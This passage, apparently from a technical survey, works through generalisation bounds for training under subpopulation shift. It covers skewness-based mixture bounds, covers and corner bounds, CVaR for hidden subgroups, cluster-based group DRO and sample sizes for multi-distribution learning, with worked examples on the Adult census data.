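The sum Σ_k λ_k²/m_k is the squared norm ‖q‖² from Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound. Mohri and colleagues rewrite it to show how far the target mixture is from the training proportions. Let r_k = m_k/m be subgroup k's share of the training data. The chi-squared divergence between λ and r is

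χ²(λ‖r) = Σ_k (λ_k − r_k)²/r_k = Σ_k λ_k²/r_k − 2 Σ_k λ_k + Σ_k r_k = Σ_k λ_k²/r_k − 1,

because both sets of proportions sum to one. The skewness s(λ) is one plus this divergence, so

s(λ) = Σ_k λ_k²/r_k = m Σ_k λ_k²/m_k.

The confidence term is then M √( s(λ) log(1/δ) / (2m) ), which is the standard term with m replaced by the effective sample size m/s(λ). The skewness s(λ) is 1 when the target has the same subgroup proportions as the training data, and larger otherwise. With 9,000 examples from one subgroup, 1,000 from another and an even target, the skewness is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78, which gives the effective sample size of 3,600 found earlier.

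Skewness is convex in λ, so over the full simplex it is largest at a corner, where all the weight is on one subgroup. At the corner for subgroup k it equals 1/r_k = m/m_k, so its maximum is m divided by the size of the smallest sample. Both the preprint and the published paper give this maximum as the largest 1/m_k, which cannot be right because skewness is never below 1. Dividing the skewness by m gives 1/m_k, as Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020) correctly state in *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data*. In the example with samples of 9,000 and 1,000, the maximum is 10. In the Adult census data that Mohri and colleagues use, where 413 of 32,561 people hold doctorates, it is about 79.

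An earlier bound by Liu, Zhou and Luo (2015) also covers a fixed mixture of sources. According to Mohri and colleagues, its complexity term is proportional to √m times the largest λ_k/m_k, whereas their own bound uses √(Σ_k λ_k²/m_k). For a given m, Liu's quantity therefore depends only on the largest weight given to any single example. Suppose that subgroup 1 has one example and a target share of 1/√m, while subgroup 2 has the other m − 1 examples. Liu's quantity is then √m × (1/√m)/1 = 1 however large m becomes, so the bound never improves. The other quantity is about √(2/m), which shrinks as m grows. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.014, and giving one example 1% of the total weight roughly halves the effective sample size, to about 5,000. Mohri and colleagues call their quantity strictly tighter, although the two are equal when every example has the same weight.

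### The bound in terms of VC dimension

For a loss that counts mistakes, skewness also controls the complexity term. On a fixed sample, each hypothesis gives a vector with one entry per example, equal to λ_k/m_k if the hypothesis gets the example wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The Euclidean length of this vector is at most

√( Σ_k m_k (λ_k/m_k)² ) = √(s(λ)/m).

In its general form, Massart's lemma applies to any N vectors of length at most ρ: the average over random signs of the largest sum Σ_i σ_i a_i is at most ρ √(2 log N). Sauer's lemma limits N. If H has VC dimension d and m ≥ d, its hypotheses produce at most (em/d)^d different patterns of mistakes on m examples. Combining the two gives

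R_m(G, λ) ≤ √( 2 s(λ) d log(em/d) / m ).

The preprint has a stray factor of 1/m in the step that uses Massart's lemma, but its final result is correct.

With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, the term 2R_m(G, λ) is at most 0.25 if the target has the training proportions. For the even target with a skewness of 2.78, the limit is 0.42. Mansour and colleagues give the corresponding guarantee for training. If a learner minimises the weighted loss for a fixed λ, the resulting model's loss on D_λ exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H by at most

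4M √( (s(λ)/m) (d log(em/d) + log(1/δ)) ).

### Is the dependence on skewness necessary?

In the preprint, Mohri and colleagues wrote that skewness also appears in a lower bound, which they promised for the final version. The published paper's main text has no such result of its own and instead cites a theorem by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010). Importance weighting gives each training example a weight w equal to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. If every example carries a subgroup label, this weight is λ_k/r_k, and the average of w² over the training distribution equals the skewness.

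One of their simulations shows why the average of w² matters. Both the target and training distributions were mixtures of two Gaussians. When the training Gaussians had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the target ones, the classifier's error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. When the ratio was 0.75, the classifier learned fairly quickly. The average of w² is infinite in the first case and finite in the second. For subgroups, it is finite as long as every subgroup has some data, because no weight exceeds m divided by the smallest sample size.

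The argument Cortes and colleagues use to prove their lower bound does not carry over to the setting of Mohri and colleagues, where the sample sizes m_k are fixed. Cortes and colleagues consider a class that contains a hypothesis with loss 1 on every example. They show that if the largest weight is not too large for the sample, there is a small constant probability that some hypothesis's weighted empirical loss is off by at least √(χ²/(4m)), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The weighted loss of the always-wrong hypothesis is the average weight, which varies because their examples are independent draws from a single distribution and the number from each subgroup is therefore random. When the m_k are fixed, the examples' weights λ_k/m_k sum to exactly 1, so the estimate for the always-wrong hypothesis has no error.

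A different hypothesis gives a lower bound for fixed sample sizes. Suppose that its loss on each example is 0 or M with equal probability, whatever the subgroup. Its weighted empirical loss is then a weighted sum of coin tosses, with mean M/2 and standard deviation (M/2) √(s(λ)/m). By the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how tightly a random variable can concentrate given its second and fourth moments, the sum is at least half a standard deviation below its mean with probability at least 3/32. In that event, the expected loss exceeds the empirical loss by at least

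(M/4) √(s(λ)/m).

A guarantee that holds for any subgroup distributions must therefore grow with the square root of skewness. Particular subgroups can be easier than this worst case. If v_k is the variance of a model's loss in subgroup k, the variance of its weighted loss is Σ_k λ_k² v_k/m_k. A small subgroup on which the model is nearly always right adds little to this sum, even if its share of the target is much larger than its share of the training data.

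### From one mixture to all of them

The fixed-λ bound fails with probability up to δ for each λ, and Λ usually contains infinitely many. Mohri and colleagues therefore choose a finite cover Λ_ε, a set of mixtures such that every λ in Λ is within l1 distance ε of one of them. They apply the fixed-λ bound to each of the |Λ_ε| mixtures in the cover, with δ/|Λ_ε| in place of δ. By a union bound, the probability that any of these bounds fails is at most δ.

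It remains to pass from the cover to the rest of Λ. Let λ' be the cover point nearest to λ. For any h,

L_λ(h) − L̂_λ(h) = L_λ'(h) − L̂_λ'(h) + Σ_k (λ_k − λ'_k)(L_k(h) − L̂_k(h)).

Each difference L_k(h) − L̂_k(h) lies between −M and M, so the last sum is at most Mε. The Mε in the printed proof therefore covers the change in both the expected and the empirical loss, although only the expected loss is mentioned there.

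The complexity and skewness that come out of this argument are those of λ', not those of λ. The safe course is to use their largest values over Λ, written R_m(G, Λ) and s(Λ), and to pick the cover points from Λ itself. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H and every λ in Λ satisfy

L_λ(h) ≤ L̂_λ(h) + 2R_m(G, Λ) + Mε + M √( s(Λ) log(|Λ_ε|/δ) / (2m) ).

Taking the largest value over Λ on both sides gives a bound on the worst-mixture loss, with the worst weighted empirical loss on the right.

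Mohri and colleagues state their theorem with R_m(G, λ) and s(λ), the values for λ itself, and the published paper draws attention to the fact that the bound is better for targets near the training proportions. The proof does not quite establish this form, but a small correction does. Random signs average out any constant, so we can subtract M/2 from every loss, after which no loss is further than M/2 from zero. The complexities of λ and λ' therefore differ by at most Mε/2. By the triangle inequality, √(s(λ')/m) exceeds √(s(λ)/m) by at most ε/√m_min, where m_min is the size of the smallest subgroup sample. The theorem therefore holds with the values for λ itself if we replace Mε with 2Mε and add

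Mε √( log(|Λ_ε|/δ) / (2m_min) ).

Both corrections are small when ε is small, and ε otherwise appears only inside a logarithm. Mohri and colleagues suggest ε = 1/√m. Mansour and colleagues cover the full simplex with a grid of at most (p/ε)^(p−1) points, so log |Λ_ε| is at most (p − 1) log(p/ε). For ten subgroups and ε = 0.01, this upper limit is 62, whereas log(1/δ) is 3 at δ = 0.05. The union bound therefore makes the confidence term between four and five times as large as it is for a single λ.

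### Bounding each subgroup separately

For the full simplex, Mohri and colleagues also give a bound that needs no cover. Apply the standard bound to each of the p subgroups with probability of failure δ/p. Every subgroup's bound then holds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and averaging them with weights λ gives

L_λ(h) ≤ L̂_λ(h) + Σ_k λ_k ( 2R_k + M √( log(p/δ) / (2m_k) ) ),

where R_k is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of G on m_k examples from D_k. Because the average works for any λ, the bound holds for every mixture. *DRFLM* (2022), a paper on federated learning with noisy data, uses this result without the factor of 2. It cites Bartlett and Mendelson, whose definition of Rademacher complexity already includes a 2, but defines the complexity without it, which is probably how the factor disappeared.

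Ignoring logarithmic terms, the cover bound is never worse than the bound obtained by combining separate subgroup bounds. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so R_m(G, λ) ≤ Σ_k λ_k R_k, and similarly √(Σ_k λ_k²/m_k) ≤ Σ_k λ_k/√m_k. With p equal samples and an even target, the left side of the second inequality is smaller by a factor of √p, because the errors on different subgroups are independent and partly cancel. The separate bounds allow for all the errors having the same sign. However, the cover bound has a larger logarithmic term, roughly p log(p/ε) instead of log p.

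The table compares the guaranteed margins between expected and empirical loss for ten subgroups of 1,000 examples each. The calculations use 1,000 candidate hypotheses, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, and the corrected cover bound with the values for λ itself.

| Target mixture | Skewness | λ fixed in advance | All λ, by cover | All λ, by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal shares | 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
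| Half from one subgroup, the rest shared equally | 2.8 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| All from one subgroup | 10 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

If the other nine subgroups share the remainder equally, the separate bounds become tighter once one subgroup supplies more than about 62% of the target. They are also better for the full simplex, because its worst mixture is a single subgroup and the cover does not help there. The cover bound is better for targets near the training proportions, and its advantage grows with the complexity of H because the term the cover adds does not depend on H. Having many subgroups favours the separate bounds in the confidence term but the cover bound in the complexity term.

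Mohri and colleagues left open whether some bound improves on both. In *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness*, Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for a learner that also penalises the gap between the worst-off and best-off clients, which can make some weights negative. Their bound uses the maximum skewness and a covering number, but they describe its derivation as almost equivalent to the original, so their result doesn't settle the question. A developer can always use the tighter of the two bounds for each λ by applying both with δ/2 in place of δ.

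In many cases one can do better by using linearity again. Suppose that Λ has flat sides and N corners, as it does when the developer sets lower and upper limits on each subgroup's share. Apply the fixed-λ bound to each corner with δ/N in place of δ. Every λ in Λ is a weighted average of corners, and L_λ(h) − L̂_λ(h) is the same weighted average of the differences at those corners. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H and every λ in Λ satisfy

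L_λ(h) ≤ L̂_λ(h) + 2R_m(G, Λ) + M √( s(Λ) log(N/δ) / (2m) ).

This bound has no Mε term, and N replaces the size of the cover. When Λ is the full simplex, whose corners are the p single subgroups, the same argument gives the separate bounds.

Suppose there are 100 clients with 1,000 examples each, and no client can supply more than 5% of the target. Nakakita and colleagues discuss mixture sets of this kind, for which the worst-mixture loss is the average loss of the worst-off fifth of the clients. Each corner gives 5% of the weight to each of 20 clients, so the maximum skewness is 5, compared with 100 for the full simplex. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ corners, but the natural logarithm of that is only 48. With 1,000 candidates and the same M, δ and ε as before, the corner bound guarantees a margin of 0.09. The separate bounds give 0.30, and the cover bound gives 0.21 with the grid that Mansour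 and colleagues use.

### Targets outside every mixture

The deployment distribution D may not be a mixture of the known subgroups at all. Mohri and colleagues add a corollary for this case. Let ‖D − D_Λ‖_1 be the l1 distance from D to the nearest mixture D_λ with λ in Λ, and let L̂_Λ(h) be the largest weighted empirical loss of h over Λ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

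L_D(h) ≤ L̂_Λ(h) + 2R_m(G, Λ) + M‖D − D_Λ‖_1 + Mε + M √( s(Λ) log(|Λ_ε|/δ) / (2m) ).

The right side uses the worst empirical loss over Λ because the developer does not know which mixture is nearest to D. Since losses lie between 0 and M, the distance penalty can be halved to (M/2)‖D − D_Λ‖_1.

The corollary gives a useful guarantee when a small part of the target is new. If 5% of callers speak a dialect with no recordings in the training data and the rest follow some mixture in Λ, the distance is at most 0.1 and the halved penalty is at most 0.05M. This allows for the model getting every new caller wrong. The guarantee is much weaker when all the data change a little. If customers move from landlines to car microphones, and the new recordings can always be distinguished from the old ones, the distance reaches its maximum of 2. The halved penalty is then M, and the bound is vacuous even if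 the model's error rate has hardly changed.

The discrepancy between D and D_λ can replace the distance penalty. The discrepancy is never larger than (M/2)‖D − D_λ‖_1. In the microphone example, it is small if no hypothesis in H is much worse on the new recordings than on the old. But estimating it requires labelled examples from the target.

A developer who has such examples can also use them to choose the mixture. Mansour and colleagues propose training one model for each λ in a finite cover of the simplex, then keeping the model with the lowest loss on m_0 labelled target examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H by at most

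E* + 2Mε + 2M √( p log(p/(δε)) / m_0 ).

Here E* is the minimum over λ of twice the largest estimation error on D_λ plus twice the discrepancy between D_λ and the target. The target sample is used only to choose among the models from the cover, so the last term depends on the number of subgroups and not on the complexity of H. Training on the target sample alone would give an error of order √(d/m_0), which is much larger if d is far above p. Mansour and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the √(p/m_0) term, up to logarithmic factors. For any algorithm, there are sources and a hypothesis class for which E* is zero and the excess loss is still of this order.

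## Choosing the subgroups and the mixtures to guard against

The bounds take the subgroups and the mixture set Λ as given, so a developer has to choose both. Finer subgroups and a wider Λ cover more of the populations a model might be used on, but they also loosen the guarantee, because some of the mixtures they include are represented by very few examples.

### What the Adult census data can support

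Mohri and colleagues split the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, into 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. Let r be the doctorates' share of the training data (1.3%) and λ their share of the target. With two subgroups, the skewness is 1 + (λ − r)²/(r(1 − r)), which rises steeply as λ moves away from r because r is small.

| Doctorates in the target | Effective sample size | Confidence term | Complexity term |
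|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (as in training) | 32,561 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 20,239 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1,631 | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 413 | 0.060 | 0.66 |

The last two columns apply to a single λ fixed in advance, with δ = 0.05, a loss that counts mistakes and an illustrative VC dimension of 10. The values for the complexity term, 2R_m(G, λ), are half of what the earlier inequality from Massart's lemma gives, because we can again subtract 1/2 from every loss, which halves the length of the loss vectors. For doctorates only, the separate subgroup bound gives 0.48 instead of the general bound's 0.66, because it counts patterns of mistakes on 413 examples rather than on all 32,561, most of which have no weight in this mixture.

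The effective sample sizes are the most useful part of the table, and a developer can calculate them before training anything. Preparing for 10% doctorates makes the effective sample a little over a third smaller than the actual one. At 12.5% it is half the actual size, and at an even split it is only 5%.

The margins guarantee little. For doctorates alone, the two terms add up to 0.54 even with the tighter figure, whereas pooled and worst-mixture training differed by about two percentage points in accuracy on this subgroup. The logistic regression in that experiment has a coefficient for each value of features such as occupation, so its VC dimension is probably closer to 100 than to 10, which would put the complexity term for doctorates above 1. Even a small margin would show only that the training loss is a fair guide to the expected loss, and both could still be high. None of these figures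 applies if the doctorates in deployment differ from the 413 in the sample in their characteristics and not just in their number.

### How wide to make Λ

A developer who knows nothing about the target proportions has to use the full simplex. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) does this for data from several clients. It also lets each client's distribution vary within a Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions reachable by moving probability a limited distance.

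With a wide Λ, a model may have to give up accuracy on the common mixtures to serve every mixture, and more data cannot remove this loss. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), the proportions of two hidden groups changed from 95:5 in training to 80:20 in testing. Two robust methods could rank survival times better in the worse-off group, but ranked them somewhat worse overall. The gain can still be worth the loss. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses CivilComments, a set of online comments divided into 16 slices by the identity mentioned and the label. Pooled training gave a mean accuracy of 0.89 but only 0.02 on the worst slice. A form of group DRO with an added allowance for shifts that the slices miss raised the worst-slice accuracy to 0.52 and lowered the mean to 0.83.

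A developer can often rule out most of the simplex with a modest sample from the deployment population. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people sampled have doctorates. A 95% confidence interval for their share runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%. At the upper end, the effective sample size is about 24,900, sixty times its value for a population made up only of people with doctorates. The interval misses the true share about one time in twenty, so the developer has to add 0.05 to the probability δ that the guarantee fails.

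Without such a sample, one can let the training data set the limit. Mohri and colleagues suggest keeping only the mixtures whose skewness is at most some constant c, which form a chi-squared ball around the training proportions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst loss in the ball is at most

(average loss at the training proportions) + √(c − 1) × (standard deviation of the subgroup losses),

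where both the average and the standard deviation weight each subgroup by its share of the training data. In the speech example with a 10:90 split, the average error rate is 17% and the standard deviation is 3 points. With c = 2 the worst error rate is therefore 20%, which occurs when African American speakers supply 40% of the words.

The ball is a flawed choice because its shape depends on the sample sizes, not on deployment conditions. With c = 2, doctorates can rise from 1.3% to 12.5% of the target, but a subgroup with half the training data can rise to 100%. If a population with 30% doctorates is plausible, leaving it out of Λ improves the bound, but that population is still just as likely to occur in deployment.

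Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, instead cap each subgroup's share at 1/α times its share in a reference population, and can also limit the divergence from that population. If the reference is the training data, the skewness is an average of the ratios λ_k/r_k with weights λ_k, so it never exceeds 1/α. The effective sample size is then at least αm, however many subgroups there are. With α = 0.1, doctorates can make up at most 12.7% of the target. The paper's bounds are PAC-Bayesian, meaning they measure complexity by how far the learner moves from a previously chosen distribution over hypotheses. These bounds also loosen as α falls and as subgroups get smaller.

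A developer may have beliefs about λ that are too vague for firm limits. Averaging the loss over a prior distribution for λ achieves less than one might hope. Because loss is linear in λ, the average equals the loss at the prior's mean, and the spread of the prior drops out. Mohri and colleagues keep the worst case and, for cross-entropy loss, replace the worst-mixture loss with

max over λ in Λ of [ L_λ(h) + log p(λ) ],

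where p is the prior density. A flat prior changes nothing. Suppose that there are two subgroups and the prior is proportional to λ(1 − λ). If the harder subgroup's loss is higher by 1, the maximum puts 62% of the weight on it, and if its loss is higher by 0.1, the maximum puts 51% on it. Gaps in average cross-entropy are often well below 1, so even this mild prior nearly fixes the mixture. A developer who wants a weaker effect has to multiply log p(λ) by a small constant, and the theory does not say which.

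### How finely to divide the data

Merging two subgroups restricts Λ, because it fixes their relative proportions at those in the training data. If the developer merges the 413 doctorates with 587 holders of other postgraduate degrees, the margin for a population drawn only from the merged subgroup falls from 0.54 to 0.37. But the guarantee no longer covers changes in the proportions within that subgroup. If doctorates make up 80% of it in deployment instead of 41%, and the model's loss is 0.1 higher on them than on the other holders, the loss on the merged subgroup rises by about 0.04. The 0.17 reduction in the margin seems to outweigh this increase, although the margin is a worst-case figure and the increase is an actual change in loss.

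According to Kim and colleagues' formula, merging subgroups under one label has no disadvantage if each plausible model does equally well on all of them. If the separate labels already exist, it may be better to keep the fine subgroups and limit their relative shares in Λ, which allows for some change within what would have been the merged subgroup.

In federated learning, treating every client as a subgroup usually divides the data too finely. For 10,000 clients with 20 examples each, the confidence term of the separate bounds is 0.55. Grouping the clients into ten clusters of 20,000 examples each reduces it to 0.01. Mohri and colleagues recommend large, fairly homogeneous clusters. They suggest grouping clients by the similarity of their distributions or by information already known about them. For a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, that information might be the user's native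 language or the app in use. The bounds assume that the subgroups were chosen without using the sample, so the developer should fit the clusters on separate data.

It can be hard to judge from familiar categories whether a subgroup is homogeneous. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, cite work on clinical risk models whose performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. They also describe a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not close the gap. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their images showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as clues to disease. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, performance was equal for both sexes.

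Alloula and colleagues reproduced this pattern in four image and text datasets, training 306 models with different subgroup definitions. In their X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Whether a patient had a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but in only half of the test images. Some groupings did much better than pooled training, while others did worse. The best results for a given set of subgroups sometimes came from training with a different set.

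Their explanation is that a grouping works if reweighting its subgroups can bring the training data close to the test distribution, as measured by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. The mixture bounds lead to a similar conclusion. Reweighting by sex alone can only produce mixtures in which pacemaker and diagnosis agree 80% to 95% of the time, and the nearest is at an l1 distance of 0.68 from the test distribution. Subgroups defined by pacemaker and diagnosis reduce the distance to 0.32. Using all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis reduces it to zero, with a skewness of 3.4. A performance gap between two subgroups is therefore a reason to look for its cause, but doesn't by itself justify training with those subgroups.

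### When a mixture can count as one distribution

Vardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning and Generalization with Mixture Data*, study when a learner can ignore the subgroups. Let γ_k be the total variation distance between D_k and the training mixture. For losses between 0 and M, a version of their result bounds the Rademacher complexity on the mixture by the complexity on D_k plus γ_k M. If γ_k M is no larger than the complexity on D_k, the complexity on the mixture is at most twice the complexity on that single subgroup.

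The printed proof uses the distance between single examples where it needs the distance between whole samples, which can be many times larger. The result still holds for bounded losses, because we can pair n examples from the mixture with n examples from D_k so that, on average, nγ_k of the pairs differ, and each differing pair changes the complexity by at most M/n.

Meeting this condition guarantees little, as the Adult data show. The distance between the non-doctorates and the training mixture is at most 0.013, the doctorates' share. The complexity of the non-doctorate data is about 0.037 if we take the VC limit as its value, so the mixture meets the condition. It does so because doctorates are rare, not because they resemble anyone else. The result applies only to the loss on the training mixture, so it gives no guarantee for a population with more doctorates.

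Vardhan and colleagues also study least-squares regression in which every subgroup has the same best predictor and only the inputs differ. Their conditions on γ for keeping the usual error rate are √(d/n) for linear functions of d features, about n^(−1/3) for Lipschitz functions (those with limited slope) and about n^(−2/5) for functions that are also convex. The condition is stricter for the convex functions because the error rate to be preserved is lower. Vardhan and colleagues describe the later classes in this list as more complex, but the convex functions are a subset of the Lipschitz ones. Linear functions need no condition, since the average error of least squares on the training inputs is the same for any inputs that determine the coefficients.

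Their last result allows subgroups to have different linear predictors. Let ζ be the noise level, ν the standard deviation of each input and Δ the largest distance between two subgroups' coefficient vectors. If Δ is at most ζ/ν, the learner approaches the best single predictor for the training mixture about as fast as it would with one subgroup. But with a 99:1 mixture and Δ = ζ/ν, that predictor's expected loss on the rare subgroup is nearly twice the minimum possible, and more data from the same mixture will not reduce it. Pooling the subgroups is therefore safe when the deployment proportions will match the training ones. Under subpopulation shift, a developer needs to compare the losses on each subgroup.

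### Unlabelled subgroups and conditional value-at-risk

Developers often don't know which subgroup an example comes from. For example, lenders in the United States are not allowed to ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sorts methods by whether subgroup labels are available for all, some or none of the data. It notes that Yang and colleagues found it surprisingly effective to train for the worst-performing class, which requires only the ordinary class labels.

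Average loss alone gives a weak guarantee for hidden subgroups. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that if a non-negative quantity has average a, its average on a subgroup that makes up a share w of the population is at most a/w. A model with a 5% error rate could therefore be wrong half the time on a tenth of the population.

To guard against this possibility, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, train for the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. They assume that subpopulations differ in their inputs but not in how labels depend on inputs. Let P be the distribution of inputs and Z(x) the expected loss on input x. A subpopulation Q has a share of at least α if P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α and some distribution Q′. Then aQ never exceeds P, so the ratio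 w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/α. Conversely, if w is at most 1/α everywhere, then P − αQ is never negative, and rescaling it gives a valid Q′. The worst subpopulation therefore has the w that maximises E[wZ], the average of wZ over P, subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

For any number η,

E[wZ] = η + E[w(Z − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E[max(Z − η, 0)].

The two sides are equal if η is the value that Z exceeds on a fraction α of inputs, and w is 1/α on those inputs and 0 on the rest. (If many inputs have Z exactly equal to η, they share whatever weight is left.) Hence

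largest E_Q[Z] over all Q with share at least α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(Z − η, 0)] }.

This quantity is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of Z over the worst fraction α of inputs. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of input, with an expected loss of 0.5 on one, 0.3 on another and 0.1 on the remaining eight. The average loss is 0.16. For α = 0.2, the CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, 0.4, and the formula with η = 0.3 gives 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4. The cap that Atbir and colleagues place on labelled subgroups leads to the same quantity, with subgroups in place of inputs.

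Small subgroups are no easier to protect without labels. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that, in the worst case, no method can estimate CVaR from n examples with error below order 1/√(αn). To cover the doctorates in the Adult data, α has to be 413/32,561, so αn is again 413.

Z is an expected loss, whereas a more common method takes the CVaR of the observed losses and so also guards against subpopulations picked out by their labels. This is far too cautious when the loss counts mistakes. If a model is wrong on 17% of examples, its worst tenth are all mistakes, so its CVaR for α = 0.1 is 1, as it is for any model with an error rate of at least α. When the error rate is below α, the CVaR is the error rate divided by α, so minimising it is the same as pooled training.

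Duchi and colleagues give an example in which one line through the origin is fitted to two groups. The majority, 85% of the data, lies to the right of zero and has noisy labels, while the minority lies to the left and has noiseless labels. Training on the pooled data gives a line that fits the majority. The CVaR of observed losses puts its weight on noisy points, most of which are also in the majority, and overstates the true worst case. The CVaR of expected losses ignores the noise, and minimizing it gives a line that works for both groups.

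Expected loss on an input is hard to estimate from a single label. If several people label each input, the average loss over their labels estimates it. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that expected loss varies smoothly with the inputs, so that neighbouring examples can be used in place of repeated labels. With n examples and k features, their bound on the error then shrinks at best like n^(−1/(k+1)). For ten features, halving this bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

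In simulations, the method did much better than this rate suggests. Even with 50 features, it beat both pooled training and the CVaR of observed losses once it had more than 1,000 examples. It also worked well with a wrong guess for α. When the researchers trained with α = 0.3 and the minority's true share was 15%, the worst-case loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model trained with knowledge of the groups, for every share they used in testing.

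The assumption about labels is harder to check. When predicting whether offenders will reoffend, for example, unmeasured factors such as income may differ between groups even among people with the same recorded features. If these factors change the expected loss on any input by at most some amount, which someone must specify, the worst-case loss rises by at most that amount.

### Diverse distributions and estimated subgroups

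A minimum share of the training data offers no protection to inputs that the training data barely contain. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, therefore measure diversity against the uniform distribution over a chosen domain of inputs. They guard against every distribution whose entropy is at most κ below that of the uniform distribution. If a learner can reach the same error rate, below one half, whatever distribution it trains on, they prove that training on the uniform distribution gives the best guarantee. For an error rate of u on the uniform distribution, the error on any sufficiently diverse distribution is at most the smaller of

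(κ + log 2)/log(1/u) and u + √(κ/2).

With u = 0.01 and κ = 1, this bound is 0.37. To include a subgroup spread evenly over a tenth of the domain, κ has to be log 10, or about 2.3, which raises the bound to 0.65. Yet the error on that subgroup cannot exceed 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The bound is higher because the same set also contains distributions that put most of their weight on inputs the model gets wrong.

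Loukas and colleagues note that their theorem does not account for finite samples, the built-in preferences of the learning method or anything known about the target. In practice the developer has to reweight the data towards uniformity. Large weights on rare inputs make the estimates noisier, so Loukas and colleagues suggest capping or smoothing the weights. Uniformity also depends on how the developer represents the inputs. The approach seems best suited to a developer who can describe the range of possible inputs but has no idea how often each will occur.

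Another option is to estimate the missing subgroup labels. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) do this in *No Subclass Left Behind* with a method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary classifier and clusters the activations of its second-to-last layer within each class. It then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as subgroups. The reasoning is that the first classifier's predictions depend only on these activations, so if it does worse on one subgroup than on another in the same class, the activations of the two subgroups must differ to some extent.

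| Dataset and hard subgroup | Pooled training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on the wrong background) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA (blond men) | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten digits (rare 8s) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

The figures are accuracies on the worst subgroup. Imperfect clusters explain much of the remaining gap. On CelebA, the cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. A model can misclassify 70% of the blond men in such a cluster and still have an error rate of only 10% on the cluster as a whole. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained image model, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, and worst-subgroup accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, these features did worse than the original ones.

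Clustering can also reveal subgroups that nobody had thought to label. In one skin lesion dataset, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into several clusters. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in each of the others. Training on the clusters did not improve results on this dataset, but a clinic could use them to see where the classifier is weak.

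Clustering protects fewer subgroups than CVaR and depends on finding the right ones. Sohoni and colleagues prove that GEORGE can match the usual 1/√n rate of group DRO with true labels, but only if each subgroup is Gaussian in a feature space the learner can recover. Too many clusters also make the measured worst case unstable and too pessimistic. The advantage of clustering over CVaR is that it does not focus training on arbitrary collections of hard examples.

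Methods that infer subgroups still benefit from some true subgroup labels. *ProME* (2026) infers subgroups for the training data but uses true ones in the validation set to choose the final model. On Waterbirds, GEORGE's worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.8% when Sohoni and colleagues used true subgroup labels in the validation set to select the model.

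## Collecting samples from each subgroup

The bounds so far take the sample sizes m_k as given, but a developer who is still collecting data can choose them. The developer will want to know how many examples it takes to find a hypothesis whose worst-subgroup loss is within ε of OPT, the lowest worst-subgroup loss of any hypothesis in H. Let d be the VC dimension of H, and let the loss be the zero-one loss.

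The simplest plan is to take the same number of examples from each of the p subgroups. Skewness is then at most p, so the VC bound requires about pd/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 100 and p = 50, that is 5,000/ε². A learner that decides as it goes which subgroup to sample needs only about (d + p)/ε², or 150/ε². Researchers call this problem multi-distribution learning, and they call collecting data this way on-demand sampling.

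### Why a fixed plan is expensive

Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, notes that pd/ε² examples are necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence, which means that empirical loss is close to expected loss for every hypothesis on every subgroup. Training needs fewer examples, because only the hypothesis it selects has to do well. But a sampling plan fixed in advance still needs on the order of pd/ε² examples, a lower bound that Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) call inevitable for data collected beforehand in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*.

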